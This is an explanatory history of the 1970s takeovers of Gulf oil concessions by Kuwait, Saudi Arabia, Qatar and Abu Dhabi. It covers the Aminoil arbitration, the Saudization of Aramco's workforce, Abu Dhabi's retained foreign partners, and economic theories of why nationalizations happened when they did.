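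Kuwait had made a very good purchase. If the Saudi figures above are a guide, a 60 percent share added $2.23 to the state's average income per barrel. At 3 million barrels a day, the extra income of about $6.7 million a day would recover the $112 million in less than three weeks. This assumes that buyers would pay 93 percent of the posted price. Japan's trade ministry advised its oil companies to offer Kuwait no more than that, while the Kuwaiti government refused any bid below the full posted price of $11.55.

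### Kuwait takes the remaining 40 percent

Kuwait acted before the planned review could take place. In February 1975 it created a separate oil ministry under Abdul Muttaleb al-Kazemi, and on March 5 he said that the state was taking full control of its oilfields immediately. He planned to discuss the terms with BP and Gulf the following week. *Oil fields taken by Kuwait* (The Press, 1975) reports that Kuwaiti sources could not explain what "immediate effect" meant in practice but insisted that the talks would not change the decision. The sources expected Kuwait to pay net book value, probably $60 million to $80 million.

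The talks were acrimonious and lasted until December. Kuwait paid the companies $50.5 million for the last 40 percent and gave them a long-term supply agreement. Time's *Oil* called Kuwait the first Arab country to own all of its producing company. The Assembly approved the deal in 1976.

The company's price had fallen sharply while the price of its oil rose. Under the 1972 agreement, Kuwait was to pay $150 million for 25 percent, which valued the whole company at $600 million. The 1974 deal valued it at about $187 million, and the 1975 deal at about $126 million. The main reason was probably that the valuation method changed. The 1972 price used updated book value, while the later prices appear to reflect the net book value that the host states had wanted all along, or less. Once the companies had lost control of the oil price, they could no longer insist on a higher valuation.

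Qatar went through similar stages with less public argument. In early 1974 it was asking for 60 percent of its main producers, whose owners included BP, Shell, Exxon, Mobil and CFP. It got that share the same year, then took over the rest of its onshore production in 1976 and its offshore production in 1977. Abu Dhabi also took 60 percent but stopped there.

### Saudi Arabia's slower purchase

Yamani said in December 1973 that even 51 percent was "not satisfactory". The Saudi state raised its share of Aramco to 60 percent in 1974, in a deal that included voting rights as well as a share of the concession, according to the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Oil affairs in Saudi Arabia*. Aramco's history calls the 60 percent stake a compromise, because other OPEC members were pressing for immediate full nationalization.

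The Saudi government had expected to buy the remaining 40 percent of Aramco by the end of 1974, but the talks stalled. In December 1975, around the time of Kuwait's settlement, Yamani met Aramco's four American owners secretly in London. Gunmen then took him and other OPEC ministers hostage in Vienna, which delayed the next round of talks.

That round took place in Panama City, Florida, in March 1976. The White House briefing note *Panama City Aramco Meeting* (1976) states that the US government arranged security but had no part in the agenda. The two sides discussed how Saudi Arabia would take full ownership, including payment, management, fees for the companies' services and their future access to oil. After five days, Yamani said the final details would take a month or so, according to The Press' *Oil price prediction* (1976).

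The agreement took four years to complete. The government announced it in February 1979, and the two sides signed it in 1980, with financial terms backdated to 1976. The backdating suggests that they had settled the main points at or soon after Panama City and left the formal transfer for later.

In December 1979, with the purchase still incomplete, Time examined possible reasons for the delay. Critics suspected that Aramco had persuaded the Saudis to go slowly because a sale would cost its owners heavy US capital gains tax. Saudi officials denied this and said the takeover was imminent. Other skeptics thought the state might already have bought the company and be paying for it with cheap oil, which would avoid the tax. Aramco's owners were getting oil for $18 a barrel when OPEC's official ceiling was $23.50.

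The cheap-oil theory doesn't fit the figures well. Aramco's refineries, pipelines and ports were worth about $2 billion, so the companies' 40 percent was worth about $800 million. At 9.5 million barrels a day, a discount of $5.50 a barrel came to roughly that much every fifteen days, and it had lasted since July. Yamani was also accusing the companies of profiteering from Saudi generosity, which would have been an odd complaint if the discount was payment for their shares.

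The companies had a simpler reason not to hurry, since Aramco was paying them $800 million to $900 million a year by experts' estimates. The Saudi government already set the price of the oil and collected most of the profit, so it could wait too.

After 1980 the operator was still the Arabian American Oil Company, an American corporation that now worked for the Saudi state. In November 1988, fifteen years after Saudi Arabia acquired its first shares in the operator, the Saudi cabinet created the Saudi Arabian Oil Company to replace it. The oil minister, Hisham Nazer, said that technical and marketing arrangements with other companies would continue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role*.

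### The Aminoil award

Aminoil was a small American producer on Kuwait's border with Saudi Arabia that accounted for about 2.5 percent of Kuwait's output in 1972. Its oil was heavy, high in sulfur and expensive to refine. R. J. Reynolds, the tobacco company, had bought it in 1970 for $40 million. Aminoil's 1948 concession was due to last sixty years, and Article 17 barred the ruler from annulling it, in much the same terms as the Kuwait Oil Company's agreement did.

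Aminoil's negotiations with Kuwait are unusually well documented because they ended in arbitration. The Arbitration Tribunal's *Ad-Hoc-Award, Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL), 21 ILM 976* (1982) sets out both sides' offers. In 1971 Aminoil proposed that Kuwait take over its assets and keep it on as a contractor, but the government was not interested. In July 1973 the two sides drafted new terms that raised the tax rate from 57 to 80 percent. Kuwait's Assembly never ratified the draft, but Aminoil agreed that December to pay as if it were in force. The company could afford to because higher oil prices lifted its profits from about $4 million in 1973 to nearly $25 million in 1974 and $41 million in 1976.

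Kuwait then demanded the rates adopted at the end of 1974. Aminoil replied that those rates would make it lose money on every barrel. In April 1977 the company asked for a profit of $18 million to $20 million a year, or about 70 cents a barrel. Kuwait first considered $4.5 million to $6 million fair, then went up to $7.5 million, or about 25 cents a barrel. On May 21 Kuwait gave Aminoil a month to agree or face a shutdown.

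On June 22, a day after the deadline passed, Aminoil offered instead to give Kuwait its assets free of charge if the government dropped its past claims and hired the company to run the operation for ten years. Kuwait accepted the idea of a takeover but wanted to settle the old claims and offered only a short marketing contract. In August Aminoil valued its Kuwaiti assets at $44.6 million after liabilities and offered $5 million in cash toward the government's claims, but got no answer. On September 19, 1977, Kuwait ended the concession by decree and took everything, promising fair compensation.

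Aminoil claimed about $2.6 billion for the loss of its concession. The three arbitrators ruled in March 1982 that Kuwait had acted lawfully. They held that a state could promise not to nationalize a company, but only expressly and for a limited time. In their view, general wording such as Article 17 ruled out only confiscation, which did not include a takeover with fair payment. They also found that years of changes accepted by both sides had altered the nature of the contract. One arbitrator, the British judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, disagreed about Article 17. He called it an illusion that money could keep a forced takeover from being confiscatory, though he accepted the final award.

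The arbitrators then had to value the company. They rejected Kuwait's proposal to use net book value because it suited only recent investments whose original cost was still close to their replacement cost. They also rejected Aminoil's proposal to use its projected profits to the end of the concession in 2008. They started from the cost of replacing the assets in their used condition and added something for the value of a working business. They set the profits Aminoil could reasonably have expected at $10 million a year, because the company had itself come to accept a moderate return.

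This gave a value of $206 million. Aminoil owed Kuwait $123 million in taxes and other liabilities, which left $83 million. Interest at 7.5 percent and a further 10 percent a year for inflation raised the final payment to $179 million. Hunter and Sinclair point out that the tribunal explained its calculations only briefly and never said how many years of future profit it had counted, so other companies could not easily apply its method. Hunter had been one of Kuwait's lawyers in the case.

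BP and Gulf had received $162.5 million in the 1974 and 1975 deals for all of the Kuwait Oil Company, which produced the great bulk of Kuwait's oil. The tribunal valued the much smaller Aminoil at more than that before deducting its debts. The comparison is not quite fair because Aminoil's assets included a refinery, replacement costs had risen with inflation, and BP and Gulf also got a supply agreement. Still, the difference is so large that the negotiated sums are hard to regard as an independent measure of what the companies were worth. The tribunal did not treat the Gulf states' settlements at net book value as evidence of what the law required.

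### How voluntary were the negotiated takeovers?

| Date and state | Method | Share taken | Basis of payment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1971, Libya | Nationalization | All of BP's operations | Disputed; BP went to arbitration | Soviet buyers took small amounts of the oil |
| June 1972, Iraq | Nationalization | All the northern fields | About $300 million in oil, offset by back taxes | Output fell nearly 15% in 1972; settlement in 1973 |
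| September 1973 and February 1974, Libya | Nationalization | 51% of nine companies, then the rest of three | Compensation promised in 1974, without details | Gulf states' 25% looked low |
| January 1974, Kuwait | Negotiated purchase | 60% | $112 million | The Assembly ratified it after a split |
| 1974, Saudi Arabia | Negotiated purchase | 60% | Agreed with the owners | American companies kept 40% |
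| December 1975, Kuwait | Takeover announced first, then negotiated | Remaining 40% | $50.5 million | Long-term supply agreement |
| September 1977, Kuwait | Nationalization of Aminoil | 100% | Set by arbitration | Kuwait paid $179 million in 1982 |
| 1980, Saudi Arabia | Negotiated purchase | Remaining 40% | Agreed terms, backdated to 1976 | The old company kept operating for the state |

Each settlement gave the next government a reason to ask for more. Katz expected Iraq's seizure to harden Yamani's position, and four months later the companies raised their offer from 20 to 25 percent. Libya then took 51 percent, Kuwait got 60, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar matched Kuwait within the year. Kuwait claimed full ownership in March 1975, a year before Aramco's owners met in Panama City to discuss the same thing. By then the moderate states were raising their demands mainly in response to one another,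 not to Libya or Iraq.

Two things complicate this account. Oil prices rose sharply after Libya took 51 percent and before Kuwait took 60, so it is impossible to say how much higher prices and Libya's example each contributed. Yamani also used the radicals as leverage. Katz observed that he had long held up Iraq as a bogeyman to frighten the companies, and his warnings became more convincing as Iraq seized more.

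There is a good case for calling the takeovers "negotiated." Ellen Wald, a historian of Aramco quoted by Arab News, describes Yamani persuading the Americans that what Saudi Arabia wanted was also good for them. Kuwait Petroleum Corporation says Kuwait's government chose participation deliberately, for much the same reasons as Yamani, and was not yet ready to sell all its own oil. The companies therefore had some bargaining power, and Iraq's losses in 1972 showed what a government risked by ignoring it. Aramco's owners kept their 40 percent for six years after the Saudis took a majority, and earned a great deal from it.

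The counterargument is that the companies were never free to refuse. Kuwait announced that it owned the last 40 percent before discussing the price. Frank Jungers, who ran Aramco at the time, said the company had even obeyed the 1973 oil embargo "in lieu of being nationalized". An Aramco official quoted by Ghobashy expected governments to leave "just enough in terms of profits to keep the majors operating here", which is close to what the tax rates of November 1974 did.

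In the Aminoil arbitration, the company argued that it had accepted the 1973 terms under duress, and the tribunal disagreed. Fitzmaurice, one of the arbitrators, thought there had unquestionably been a background threat of shutdown, but that Aminoil had agreed mainly because it wanted to keep operating in Kuwait. The same seems true of the larger companies. They could bargain over the price, the timing and their future role, but by 1974 they could no longer stop the host government from taking ownership.

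The oil companies in Kuwait also cared less about the price of their assets than about staying in business there. BP and Gulf Oil accepted $50.5 million and a contract for oil. Aminoil offered to hand over its wells and refinery without payment in exchange for ten years' work, and it took Kuwait to arbitration only after the government refused.

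## Who ran the oil fields afterwards, and why did Abu Dhabi keep foreign partners?

Saudi Arabia took over Aramco well before it could run the company itself. The state held most of Aramco from 1974 and all of it from 1980, yet an American was still chief executive in early 1988. Abu Dhabi has owned 60 percent of its main oilfields since 1974. It could have kept all of the onshore fields in 2014, but it sold 40 percent to foreign companies again.

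### Aramco's workforce during the takeover

In 1970 Saudis seemed close to being able to run Aramco. The company's report for that year, *A Review of Operations by the Arabian American Oil Company*, lists 8,630 Saudis among 10,353 employees (83 percent) and only 883 Americans. Nearly four in five of the Saudis had worked there for at least fifteen years. According to McMurray, company planners expected automation and better training to shrink the workforce to 6,000 within a decade, including just 400 Americans.

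Then world demand for oil surged. Aramco's output rose from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1970 to 9.6 million in 1980, and from 1975 the company was also planning a national gas network that it expected to cost $12 billion to $14 billion. As its workforce grew, the Saudi share fell, from 82 percent of 10,107 employees in 1971 to 74 percent of 20,067 in 1976. *Saudi Arabia* (Metz 1993), a country study for the US Library of Congress, gives about 22,000 Saudis in a workforce of 38,000 for 1980, or about 58 percent.

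| Year | State's stake | Employees | Saudi share | Saudi share of supervisory posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | none | 10,353 | 83% | 38% |
| 1976 | 60% | 20,067 | 74% | 46% |
| 1980 | 100% | about 38,000 | 58% | over 45% |
| 1984 | 100% | 55,819 | 61% | 62% |
| 1989 | 100% | 43,248 | 73% | no figure |

The supervisory figures for 1970 and 1980 include higher managers, so that column is only a rough series. But the foreign share of Aramco's whole workforce clearly grew, from 17 percent in 1970 to 42 percent in 1980, and the number of Americans nearly quadrupled to 3,400. The state completed its purchase around the time the company relied most heavily on foreign staff.

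Many of these foreigners had come to expand the business. McMurray writes that Saudis already made up more than 90 percent of the people operating the oilfields and processing plants, so they could probably have kept the existing wells flowing with far fewer foreigners. It is much less likely that the Saudis could have nearly tripled output without them.

The Saudi share of Aramco's workforce recovered in the 1980s mainly because the oil market collapsed. The workforce peaked at 61,227 in 1982 and fell to about 43,500 by 1987, and foreigners had held more than 14,000 of the 17,000 jobs the company cut. Aramco employed fewer Saudis in 1989 than in 1984, although their share of the workforce was 12 percentage points higher.

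### Who held the senior posts

Supervisors were the lowest level of management, and Saudis were much rarer at higher levels. In 1972 Saudis held 12 percent of management jobs and headed four of Aramco's 44 departments. Ali al-Naimi's department produced oil, while the other three dealt with personnel, public relations and local business. Aramco forecast in a study that year that Saudis would hold 28 percent of executive and department-head posts by 1990, eight years after the state was due to reach 51 percent ownership.

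Frank Jungers, who became chairman in late 1973, thought this was too slow. He expected the government to demand more Saudi managers once it owned part of the company, and he wanted candidates ready. Aramco's own scholarship system was one obstacle. The company paid for Saudi employees to go to university but reviewed their progress after two years. In the early 1970s, the managers who had sponsored them stopped as many as 60 to 70 percent from continuing, largely because they wanted their staff back at work. Without a degree, they had little hope of reaching management. Jungers told the committee in charge to support the students who deserved it. In August 1974, Aramco appointed its first Saudi vice president, Faysal al-Bassam, to run public affairs.

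The Saudi government mostly stayed out of appointments, but it monitored them. Yamani asked for a confidential chart of the top jobs at Aramco. A green box meant that a Saudi held the job, a striped box meant that a Saudi could take it within two years, and a green outline meant that there was a possible Saudi candidate but no date. Staff called it the "greening of Aramco" chart. They carried it to and from Riyadh by hand and otherwise kept it in a safe.

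Al-Naimi was one of the people Yamani followed most closely. He started at Aramco at eleven, according to Metz, and the company later paid for much of his education. He became a vice president in 1975, at 40, senior vice president for oil operations in 1978, and president in January 1984. He became chief executive in 1988, fourteen years after the state bought its majority, when John Kelberer, the last American in the job, retired.

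Aramco's largest effort to recruit educated Saudis also came late. It hired 327 Saudi college graduates in 1979 and 1980, more than in the previous twenty years combined. It also hired 1,281 Saudi high-school graduates in 1980, up from about 90 a year in the decade before 1979, and approved a training budget of nearly $300 million for 1980.

### Did the training prepare Saudis for control or delay it?

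McMurray, whose history Aramco published, attributes the smooth change of ownership to the training programs. Jungers called the development of Saudi staff his major accomplishment. Their case is strongest for the oilfields, where Saudis did most of the work before the state owned any shares.

*Pro-Social Policies and Impression Management* (2023), a business history that draws on the papers of former Aramco staff, argues the opposite. Its central claim is that Aramco trained Saudis for narrow jobs and kept the senior ones for Americans so that its owners would keep control of the oil, while exaggerating the opportunities in its reports to the government. In 1952 the company's own director of training wrote confidentially that workers were learning only the few skills their current jobs required. A year later, 11 Saudis held senior staff posts in a workforce of 22,345.

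A confidential company study from the period when the Saudi state was buying into Aramco refers to the company's "previous insistence" on keeping a "hard core" of American managers, partly to look after the shareholders' interests from inside. According to the study, the shareholders were expected to represent themselves from outside in future, so there was no reason why Saudis should not eventually fill every managerial and professional job.

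Aramco argued at the time that it had too few people to choose from. Saudi Arabia had a small population, hardly any other industry and very few schools, while the company's work was becoming more technical. This was a serious constraint in the 1950s. The argument is less convincing for the years just before the takeover, when the company was recruiting very few Saudis of any kind. Only 169 of its 8,630 Saudi employees in 1970 had worked there for less than five years, and its managers were pulling students out of university.

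Historians also disagree about how much conflict this caused. Robert Vitalis, whose work the 2023 article uses, emphasizes racial segregation in Aramco's housing, which he compares with segregation in other American oil camps around the world. Sarah Yizraeli, whom the article also quotes, describes the Saudi government's relations with the company as cooperative and almost free of friction. These views are compatible, because the government could get along with Aramco while many Saudi workers resented the company. About 13,000 of them went on strike in 1953, and the government helped Aramco break the strike.

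The critics have the stronger case on the narrower question of management. Metz, who is not hostile to the company, also writes that Aramco did not intend to give up its main management positions and did so only when it could no longer resist government pressure. Mel Lafrenz, Aramco's director of management development, told Time that the company had not acted out of paternalism and wanted "to stay here as long as we could."

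Jungers began promoting Saudis faster because he expected a government with shares in the company to insist on it. This suggests that at senior levels, the government's purchase of shares sped up training more than training helped bring about the purchase.

### What the former owners went on supplying

Aramco's four American owners stayed on under a service agreement, in which a former owner continues to provide staff, technology or management for a fee. They had been supplying many of the company's top managers. In 1978, four years after the state bought its majority, Hugh Goerner, a senior Exxon official, became Aramco's new president.

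Aramco drilled the wells in Saudi Arabia, but the four companies carried out advanced exploration and petroleum engineering work in the United States and Europe. Aramco didn't bring this work together at its Saudi headquarters in Dhahran until 1983, when it opened a new research and engineering center there. Until then, the state depended on foreign offices for some of the analysis of the oilfields it owned.

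The fee is usually given as 21 cents a barrel. At 1980's output of 9.6 million barrels a day, this came to about $740 million a year, not far below what experts thought the owners were earning from Aramco in late 1979. The service was cheap for the Saudis, at less than 1 percent of the $26 a barrel that their main grade of oil fetched in January 1980. The companies received a large income from a business in which they no longer had capital at risk.

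The companies cared at least as much about the oil itself. Aramco had never shipped or sold its own crude, as Time explained shortly after the 1973 war. Its owners did that through their own tankers, refineries and filling stations. In the takeover talks, they most wanted to keep their access to Saudi oil. They kept it and went on selling most of the country's output.

This arrangement also left the Saudi state dependent on four customers. In August 1982, The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis may sell oil to companies beside Aramco* reported that the government was considering other buyers because the four had let Saudi output fall to its lowest level in a decade. The companies replied that the official price of $34 a barrel was too high. The state could set the price but could not make its former partners pay it, and it did not yet have its own sales network to replace them.

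Aramco gradually built a business selling its oil abroad. It set up a tanker subsidiary in 1984. In September 1987, the Saudi oil minister told Kelberer to sell the country's quota of 3.3 million barrels a day but did not name a price. Kelberer turned to William Laney Littlejohn, a senior Aramco economist, who proposed linking the price to those of other crude oils in each region. Saudi Arabia used his method for more than two decades. Aramco also formed a joint venture with Texaco, one of its former owners, which began running refineries and supplying more than 10,000 filling stations in the United States in 1989.

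As that episode illustrates, the government decided how much oil to sell, and the company's managers worked out how to do it. This division of work did not depend entirely on who owned the shares. Aramco obeyed the king's orders to cut production in 1973, when the state owned only a quarter of the company, and the king still set output in the early 1990s, when Saudis ran it.

The Saudi state also had its own oil and minerals company, Petromin, but chose not to use it in place of Aramco. Petromin's charter, from 1962, suggested that it would one day become the national oil company. It sold fuel inside the country, owned shares in refineries and looked for oil with foreign partners, without success. Metz writes that the government cut back Petromin's role in 1975, partly because it had failed at exploration and was incompetent. The Saudis got a capable national oil company by buying Aramco,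 which the Americans had built, and keeping its staff.

Aramco worked as a contractor in much the same way when the government merged 26 local electricity companies in eastern Saudi Arabia in 1976. It built and ran the new utility for five years, lent it employees and trained Saudis to replace them. The management contract was then extended to 1983, and afterwards Aramco supplied only loaned staff and particular services. The oil companies withdrew from Aramco in a similar order, giving up management before technical help. Industry sources told the Los Angeles Times in November 1988 that the four former owners would probably stay on as contractors to the new state company.

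### Kuwait's quicker handover

Kuwait had more experience than Saudi Arabia in selling oil products. The Kuwait National Petroleum Company, founded in 1960 with the state as its main shareholder, supplied fuel at home and opened its own refinery in 1968. But BP and Gulf kept control of the country's main oilfields through the Kuwait Oil Company.

Kuwait took over oil production before it could do the work itself, going from 60 percent of the Kuwait Oil Company to full ownership in under two years. If it had waited until it was able, it would be expected to have taken over refining first and production much later. According to Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, the country was still a long way from having a complete oil industry in the mid-1970s, and its oil ministry had mainly overseen the foreign companies. Kuwait could move quickly because the company it took over was already working and kept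 producing under its new owner, and because BP and Gulf had agreed to go on buying its oil.

Kuwait then bought some of the skills and outlets it lacked. In 1980 it put its oil companies under a single corporation, which took over foreign sales from the ministry. The corporation acquired Santa Fe, an American drilling contractor, and between 1983 and 1987 it bought most of Gulf Oil's refining and marketing business in Western Europe. A country with enough money could take over production before it had developed every part of an oil company at home.

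By the early 2010s, Kuwait's state company was inefficient and struggling to maintain production despite its huge reserves. This can't fairly be blamed only on the early departure of BP and Gulf, because Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 and Kuwait's parliament has repeatedly opposed plans to bring foreign companies back. Still, Abu Dhabi had similar reserves, kept its partners and ended up with one of the better-run oil companies in the Gulf.

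### Abu Dhabi's 60 percent

Abu Dhabi produced most of its oil through two groups of foreign companies, one onshore and one offshore. In 1974 the state took 60 percent of both through its Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), and it did not take the rest. The Press' *Abu Dhabi oil deal* (1974) lists the remaining partners as BP, Shell, CFP, Exxon and Mobil onshore, and BP, CFP and a Japanese company offshore.

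Each onshore partner kept two-fifths of its original share. That left BP, Shell and CFP with 9.5 percent each, Exxon and Mobil with 9.5 percent together, and the Gulbenkian interests with 2 percent.

At first, ADNOC left most of the selling to its partners too. In the last quarter of 1974, the partners agreed to buy back 80 percent of the state's oil at 93 percent of the posted price. This came to 360,000 barrels a day from the onshore group and 168,000 from the offshore one, which implies total production of about 1.1 million barrels a day. ADNOC had to find its own buyers for the other 132,000 barrels a day, or 12 percent of the two groups' output.

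This arrangement gave the state a majority without breaking up the organization that produced the oil. ADNOC and its partners later set up joint operating companies, majority-owned by ADNOC, to run the fields. The partners contributed specialists, paid their share of new investment and took their share of the oil, but after taxes and royalties they made only about $1 a barrel. Dourian, an energy analyst, describes the ADNOC of those years as a traditional national oil company in control of all its operations, even though the big Western companies were its partners.

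### Why Abu Dhabi stopped there

Abu Dhabi may have kept foreign partners because it had too few people to run the industry alone. It had well under 100,000 citizens in the mid-1970s, while Aramco alone employed more than 34,000 Saudis a decade later. Abu Dhabi's fields had also needed more investment relative to their output than Kuwait's, and keeping the partners meant that foreigners would continue to pay 40 percent of such costs.

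Abu Dhabi could stop at a 60 percent stake more easily than Kuwait, whose elected National Assembly had forced its government to ask for more. Abu Dhabi had no elected assembly, so its ruler, Sheikh Zayed, could keep the foreign companies without winning a vote.

Abu Dhabi would also have gained little extra money by taking the last 40 percent. After the tax increases of November 1974, the Saudi state made only about 56 cents more on a barrel it owned than on one it taxed. If Abu Dhabi's figures were similar, the partners' 440,000 barrels a day would have brought the state roughly $90 million more a year. But it would have had to pay for all future investment and find buyers for all the oil.

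These reasons are all plausible, but they don't explain why Qatar took over all its production by 1977. Qatar was also small, had no elected parliament and used the same tax rates, and its fields were even more expensive to develop, judging by the price of its first 25 percent. Abu Dhabi's circumstances therefore made keeping partners sensible but not necessary, and the ruler's own judgment must have mattered a good deal. Qatar later brought in foreign partners again to develop its enormous offshore gas field, a much harder project than running its existing oil wells.

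Security is another common explanation. Abu Dhabi is a small, rich state across the Gulf from Iran, and shared ownership gave companies from Britain, France, the United States and Japan a reason to care what happened to it. This motive is hard to prove for 1974, but it is a much better fit for the way Abu Dhabi chose its partners forty years later.

### What happened when the concession ran out

The 75-year onshore concession began in January 1939. When it expired in January 2014, Abu Dhabi had full rights to the fields and did not need to nationalize anything or compensate anyone for lost years. ADNOC had four decades of experience as majority owner, and it held 100 percent of the fields for the next year. *Awakening giant* (Victor, Hults and Thurber, 2012) had ranked Abu Dhabi's oil reserves fifth in the world.

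ADNOC then offered foreign companies a combined 40 percent stake under a new forty-year contract and charged them an entry fee. It took until February 2017 to place all the shares.

| Company | Home country | Share | Approximate entry fee | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (formerly CFP) | France | 10% | $2.2 billion | January 2015 |
| Inpex | Japan | 5% | $1.1 billion | April 2015 |
| GS Energy | South Korea | 3% | $0.7 billion | May 2015 |
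| BP | Britain | 10% | $2.2 billion, in new BP shares | December 2016 |
| CNPC | China | 8% | $1.8 billion | February 2017 |
| CEFC China Energy | China | 4% | $0.9 billion | February 2017 |

The new partners paid almost $9 billion in fees, or about $220 million for each percentage point of the concession. In 1973 Abu Dhabi bought its first 25% of the same concession for roughly $72 million, or less than $3 million a point. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference. The new partners were paying for access to the oil in the ground, which the 1973 price did not include.

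They also got better terms than the old partners, as ADNOC raised the companies' profit from about $1 a barrel to about $2.85. If the fields produced 1.6 million barrels a day, a 10 percent share would earn about $166 million a year, and Total would need about thirteen years to recover its fee, not counting its share of new investment. At the old rate it would have needed nearly the whole forty years. The slow payback may be why several of the original companies were unenthusiastic. Exxon and Shell did not return, which left the onshore concession without an American partner.

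Among the newcomers, companies from China, Japan and South Korea, three of the largest buyers of Gulf oil, took half of the 40 percent. ADNOC was therefore tying important customers to its oilfields for forty years and spreading the shares among governments that might one day be useful to it, as well as getting technical help, which Total and BP were better placed to provide.

ADNOC repeated the approach offshore. As the offshore concession neared its end in 2018, The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that ADNOC planned to divide it into at least two parts and was talking to more than a dozen possible partners. ADNOC eventually split it into three concessions and kept 60 percent of each. The foreign shares went to companies from China, India, Japan, France, Italy, Spain and Austria. By early 2020 ADNOC had raised more than $19 billion from its wider drive for foreign money, according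 to *As Aramco hails record IPO, Abu Dhabi's ADNOC whips up $19 billion* (2020).

Abu Dhabi still needed foreign partners' technical help with some fields. ADNOC had owned 88 percent of Upper Zakum, a very large and difficult offshore field, and a Japanese company held the rest. In 2006 ExxonMobil, which would later leave the onshore concession, bought 28 percent from ADNOC. ADNOC sold the stake mainly to get help raising production, and the sale reduced its share to the usual 60 percent.

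Abu Dhabi still found foreign companies useful after it had learned to run its own oilfields, but that knowledge made it much less dependent on any particular company. BP and CFP had been there since the original concession, and each eventually had to pay about $2.2 billion to come back.

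## Why did the takeovers happen when they did?

Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, and the attempt ended two years later in a coup. For the next twenty years no Gulf monarchy tried to take over its main oil company. Then, between January 1973 and the end of 1974, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi each went from owning none of their main concessions to owning 60 percent.

Researchers have given several explanations for the timing: the host governments had learned the oil business, oil had become far more valuable, other governments had shown that a takeover could succeed, and the companies had lost much of their power to punish one. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which foreign investments a host government is likely to take over, and when.

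### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, gave the best-known explanation in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign company invests, it has money and skills the host lacks and can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has found oil and built wells and pipelines it can't move, the risk that justified those terms is gone, and the company can no longer credibly threaten to leave. The host also learns how the business works. Terms that seemed fair at the signing now look far too generous. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Saudi Arabia's move from a flat royalty in 1933 to half the profits in 1950 fits it well.

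A simple inequality shows what a host has to weigh. It is an illustration, not a formula that Vernon used. A host gains from a takeover when:

qV − C − L > sV

V is the future value of the business, after operating costs, if the foreign partner stays. The state already receives a share s of V through royalties and taxes. If the state took over, it would keep only a fraction q of V, because it might run the fields less well or sell the oil for less. It would also pay compensation C and suffer losses L from retaliation or interrupted supplies.

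Rearranging gives (q − s)V > C + L. A takeover can't be worthwhile unless q is larger than s, however valuable the oil is. Vernon's argument is mainly about q, which rises as the host learns.

An invented oilfield has a billion barrels left to produce. The state receives 70 percent of the value and would keep 85 percent without its foreign partner. A takeover would cost the state $200 million in compensation and $600 million from retaliation. The table ignores interest and compares oil worth $3 a barrel after costs with oil worth $11. These are roughly the values of Saudi Arabia's main grade before and after the price rises of late 1973.

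| Case | State's value after a takeover | State's value now | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a barrel | $1.75 billion | $2.10 billion | −$0.35 billion |
| $11 a barrel, retaliation still costs $600 million | $8.55 billion | $7.70 billion | +$0.85 billion |
| $11 a barrel, retaliation costs a fifth of V | $6.95 billion | $7.70 billion | −$0.75 billion |

Only the price differs between the first two rows, and the higher price turns a losing takeover into a profitable one. The break-even price is about $5.33 a barrel. If the price had stayed at $3, the state would have had to keep nearly 97 percent of the value to break even, so learning alone would have had to make it almost as good an operator as the company.

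A price rise helps a host that takes over its oil only if the host can sell the oil, as the last row shows with a boycott. In the first row, $600 million is a fifth of V. If retaliation leaves a fifth of the oil unsold, the cost of retaliation rises with the price, and in this example a takeover loses money at any price.

### High prices and weak institutions

When the oil price rises, a government could raise taxes and keep the benefit of the company's skills. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin tried to explain why governments sometimes take the whole business instead, even though it then runs less efficiently.

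Guriev and his co-authors, who also summarized their argument for the economics site VoxEU, argue that takeovers happen because nobody can force a government to keep its tax deal with an oil company. In theory, a contract could set a tax rate for every oil price and leave the company a reason to keep investing. But the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. It keeps the deal only if it expects to earn more from an efficient industry later than from a seizure now, or if other institutions at home restrain it. When the oil price is unusually high, an immediate seizure can be worth more than the future revenue. They therefore expected more takeovers when prices were high and when governments faced few checks.

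The evidence supported both predictions. An early version of the study covered 73 nationalizations from 1960 to 2002, and the published version extends to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil was above its long-run price trend and when political institutions were weak. The pattern held when the researchers compared each country only with itself at other times, so it can't be explained by some countries being more inclined to nationalize than others.

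*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) estimates the chance that a country would nationalize its oil industry in a given year, using data on 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. A very large rise in the oil price, from its average to three standard deviations above it, raised the chance from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy lowered it from 3 percent to less than 1 percent.

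The price rise between 1973 and 1974 was the largest in the sample, at 4.5 standard deviations. It raised Qatar's estimated chance of nationalizing from 35 to 62 percent, and Qatar took its majority in 1974. The estimate was much less accurate for Sudan. Sudan's estimated chance peaked at around 10 percent in the late 1970s, but it did not nationalize until 1996.

Mahdavi dates a nationalization to when a state sets up a national oil company with majority state ownership, which can be years before or after the state takes over the oilfields. Saudi Arabia had a state oil company, Petromin, from 1962, but Mahdavi dates its nationalization to 1974, when the government took most of Aramco. Uganda's 2012 nationalization created a company that had almost no part in producing oil. The results are therefore better evidence of when governments enter the oil business than of when they force foreign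 owners out.

A more basic problem with using the price to explain the Gulf takeovers is that the Gulf governments raised the posted price themselves in October 1973, when none of the four owned more than 25 percent of its main concessions. Hickel even argues that the takeovers helped cause the price rise, because they gave governments the control over production that a cartel needs. Unlike a small producer such as Gabon, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait did not have to take the world price as given. In their case, higher prices and larger ownership shares both followed from the companies' loss of power.

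The link between oil prices and takeovers reappeared decades later. Nationalizations almost stopped in the 1980s and 1990s, when oil was cheap, and resumed when it became expensive again. In December 2006 Shell had to sell a majority of its Sakhalin-2 project to Russia's Gazprom after a state agency threatened its license. The following June, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned investments worth billions of dollars in Venezuela. By then decolonization and Britain's military withdrawal were long past, so the link can't be only a coincidence of the 1970s.

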